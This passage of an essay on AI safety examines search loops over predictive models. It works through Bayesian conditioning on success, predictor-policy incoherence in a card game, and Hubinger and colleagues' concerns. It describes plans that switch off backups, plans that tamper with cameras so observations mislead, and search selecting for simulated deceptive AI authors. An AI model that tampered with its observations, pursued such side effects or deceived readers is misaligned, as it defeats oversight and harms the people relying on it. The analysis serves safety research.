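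The essay corrects for this by dividing each action's probability among successful people by its probability among everyone. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to the chance that the action succeeds. The ratio is 0.90/0.995, or about 0.9, for lottery tickets and 0.10/0.005, or 20, for investing. The division removes the factor p(w | s) from the conditioning rule and leaves the reach probability.

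In a small test of this method, GPT-2 had to write the alphabet while skipping a given letter. The program compared the model's raw scores for the next token with and without the instruction, and favoured the tokens that the instruction helped most. This correction raised the number of cases in which GPT-2 skipped the right letter from zero to eight out of 24. The program had to choose from the five most probable tokens, because the tokens that gained most across the whole vocabulary were nonsense. This is the same problem that produced "She followed the lighthouse". The test is weak evidence, since it used one old model, a simple task and a cutoff that would probably need adjusting for other tasks.

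In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) analyse a related problem that arises when success takes several good moves in a row. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next, while one who starts with a diamond wins only by choosing diamonds in all three rounds.

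Suppose a model learns from players who choose cards at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, and those who start with a heart win half the time, so one in three winners started with a diamond. A model that imitates winners also starts with a diamond one time in three. Yet it would always win after a diamond, because every winner who started that way kept choosing diamonds, and the model would too. It picks its first card as if a random player would pick the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

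A search loop can still make the mistake. If it scores each first card by the reach probability under the random players, a diamond gets 25% and a heart gets 50%, so it always chooses the heart. To avoid this, it has to score each first card by how well the loop itself would play afterwards, or compare complete three-card sequences. This is why it matters whether a tree search backs up the average result or the best one.

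Training can also correct the problem. Douglas and colleagues prove that if a model repeatedly learns from its own play and then imitates the winners again, it approaches the best strategy. In the card game, the odds of starting with a diamond double each time:

| Model | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Imitates winning random players | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
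| After two | 67% | 83% |
| After three | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues also demonstrated the problem and the remedy on simple games with Decision Transformers, models that take a desired reward as input and predict actions consistent with it. The experiments support the theory in settings with a clear reward, but the researchers leave language-model agents for later work.

Search can't correct every fault in a predictor's forecasts. In another example from the same paper, an expert knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A model that sees the trades but not the expert's information learns that buying and selling both always lead to a profit. If a loop uses this model to compare the two actions, both get a perfect score, but whichever it chooses will succeed only half the time. Searching over more candidates wouldn't help, because the model needs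 to learn from the results of its own trades.

A predictor conditioned on success predicts actions that are common among successful people, even if those actions do little to cause success. For example, buying a lottery ticket is common among successful people but does little to raise the chance of success. A search loop meets the third premise of the argument about goals only if its scores track the effects of its choices.

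### The safety case for search loops

A written target is easier to inspect than a goal in a model's parameters, and a developer can change it without retraining the model. These benefits are greatest when the score is an explicit rule. If the scorer is a trained model, the criteria it has learned are as hard to inspect as those of any other network.

The developer can also set the amount of selection, for example by limiting the number of candidates. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see a similar advantage in Decision Transformers, because a user can ask for a moderate reward instead of the highest. They warn that a careless user can just as easily ask for a reward far above anything in the training data. Their general advice is to try increasingly unlikely conditions, measure how the output improves, and stop when it no longer does, because asking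 for more than the model can deliver adds risk without benefit.

A program can discard a bad candidate before anyone acts on it, but only if generating the candidate has no side effects. An email draft is harmless until someone sends it. If the candidates are agents with access to real email accounts, one of them may send the message before the program scores it.

Reinforcement learning also selects outputs by their scores, so a model trained this way may have a goal even without a search loop. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human feedback remains a predictor, conditioned on some property of the text, rather than becoming an agent that pursues reward. They see a KL penalty as one way to make it more likely that the model remains a predictor. With a search loop, by contrast, the developer can stop the search and still have the same predictor.

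### Side effects and misleading observations

The main objection is that a written target covers only what its author thought to include. A loop that maximises a score may choose plans with side effects the score doesn't measure, and how often it does so depends on whether those side effects help raise the score. Suppose a model writes plans for speeding up software, and 1% of them do so by switching off a backup. If these plans are always faster than the rest, a loop that draws 100 plans and picks the fastest will choose one of them about 63% of the time. If the loop instead picks at random among the plans that pass a test, and switching off the backup doesn't affect how often plans pass, it will choose one of them only 1% of the time.

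Conditioning limits the damage even when the side effect helps, because it multiplies a successful plan's probability by one divided by the probability of reaching the target. If half of all plans meet the target, a dangerous plan can become at most twice as likely. If only one in a million does, a dangerous plan can become up to a million times as likely, so the limit offers little protection. This gives some mathematical support to the advice to ask for less, at least when the model rarely produces dangerous plans by itself.

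Hubinger and colleagues discuss a further danger in choosing actions by their predicted outcomes. A predictor learns to forecast observations, such as what a camera will show. If a program picks the plan for which the predictor forecasts the most happy-looking people on camera, it may choose one that interferes with the cameras. They take this problem from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others, which gives the example of a thief who steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera so that the diamond still appears to be in its vault.

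A better forecast of the camera's picture wouldn't solve this, because the forecast may already be perfectly accurate. The score has to depend on whether the diamond is there. Hubinger and colleagues think planning directly with a predictor would probably require some access to the model's internal representation of this. They would rather have the model predict useful work by people, such as a research paper, than use its forecasts to choose actions.

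### Selecting for capable simulated agents

A search may also favour texts in which the model simulates an effective agent, because effective agents reach targets more often. Suppose one text in 1,000 reads as the work of a brilliant strategist. These texts meet a difficult target 50% of the time, while the others meet it 0.1% of the time. The strategist texts then make up 33% of the successful ones. The same rule makes "coast" more common in lighthouse sentences.

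The search target selects for ability and leaves the character's other aims open. By the prediction orthogonality thesis, a capable character could have any aims. A brilliant strategist isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may only play good chess if the text is a chess game, but the target doesn't rule out dangerous aims.

Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned that a model might simulate other AI systems. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong chess game was that outstanding humans had played it, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly a computer's. Likewise, a model asked for research beyond what people could plausibly produce might predict what an AI would write, including an AI trying to deceive its readers. The model wouldn't need to be superintelligent to attempt this, just as a person can try to imitate a clever manipulator.

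Drawing more candidates could increase this risk. If each candidate independently has a probability p of simulating a deceptive AI, the first such text appears after about 1/p draws on average. For p = 1/10,000, a loop that draws 100 candidates for each of 100 questions would produce one on average. Hubinger and colleagues note that the risk wouldn't grow this way if the model were certain about whether such an AI wrote this kind of text, since then either all of the samples would be affected or none would. The loop's scorer might discard the deceptive text, or rank it first because it's so persuasive.

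A proof checker would limit what a deceptive text could achieve, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because few of the outputs people want from a powerful model can be formally verified and the checker may have flaws. They even assume that merely reading a text that simulates a malign superintelligence would always be fatal. This is a deliberately cautious planning assumption, not an experimental result.

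Their direct evidence that models attribute text to AI authors is slight. GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI, and they prompted it to name the author. It named "an AI writer" when the prompt came at the end of the article, and "Sophia" when it came at the beginning. The change might mean that the model had recognised its own style, but this was a single example, and the model's training to follow instructions may have made it more likely to mention AI.

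They list better tests among their open problems, such as showing a model expert and amateur work and asking whether a person or an AI produced each. Researchers could test search loops by asking the same question about the winning texts from 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates on the same topic. If the model attributed a larger share of the winners to AI as the number of candidates rose, that would support the concern about authorship, though it wouldn't show that the simulated authors were deceptive.
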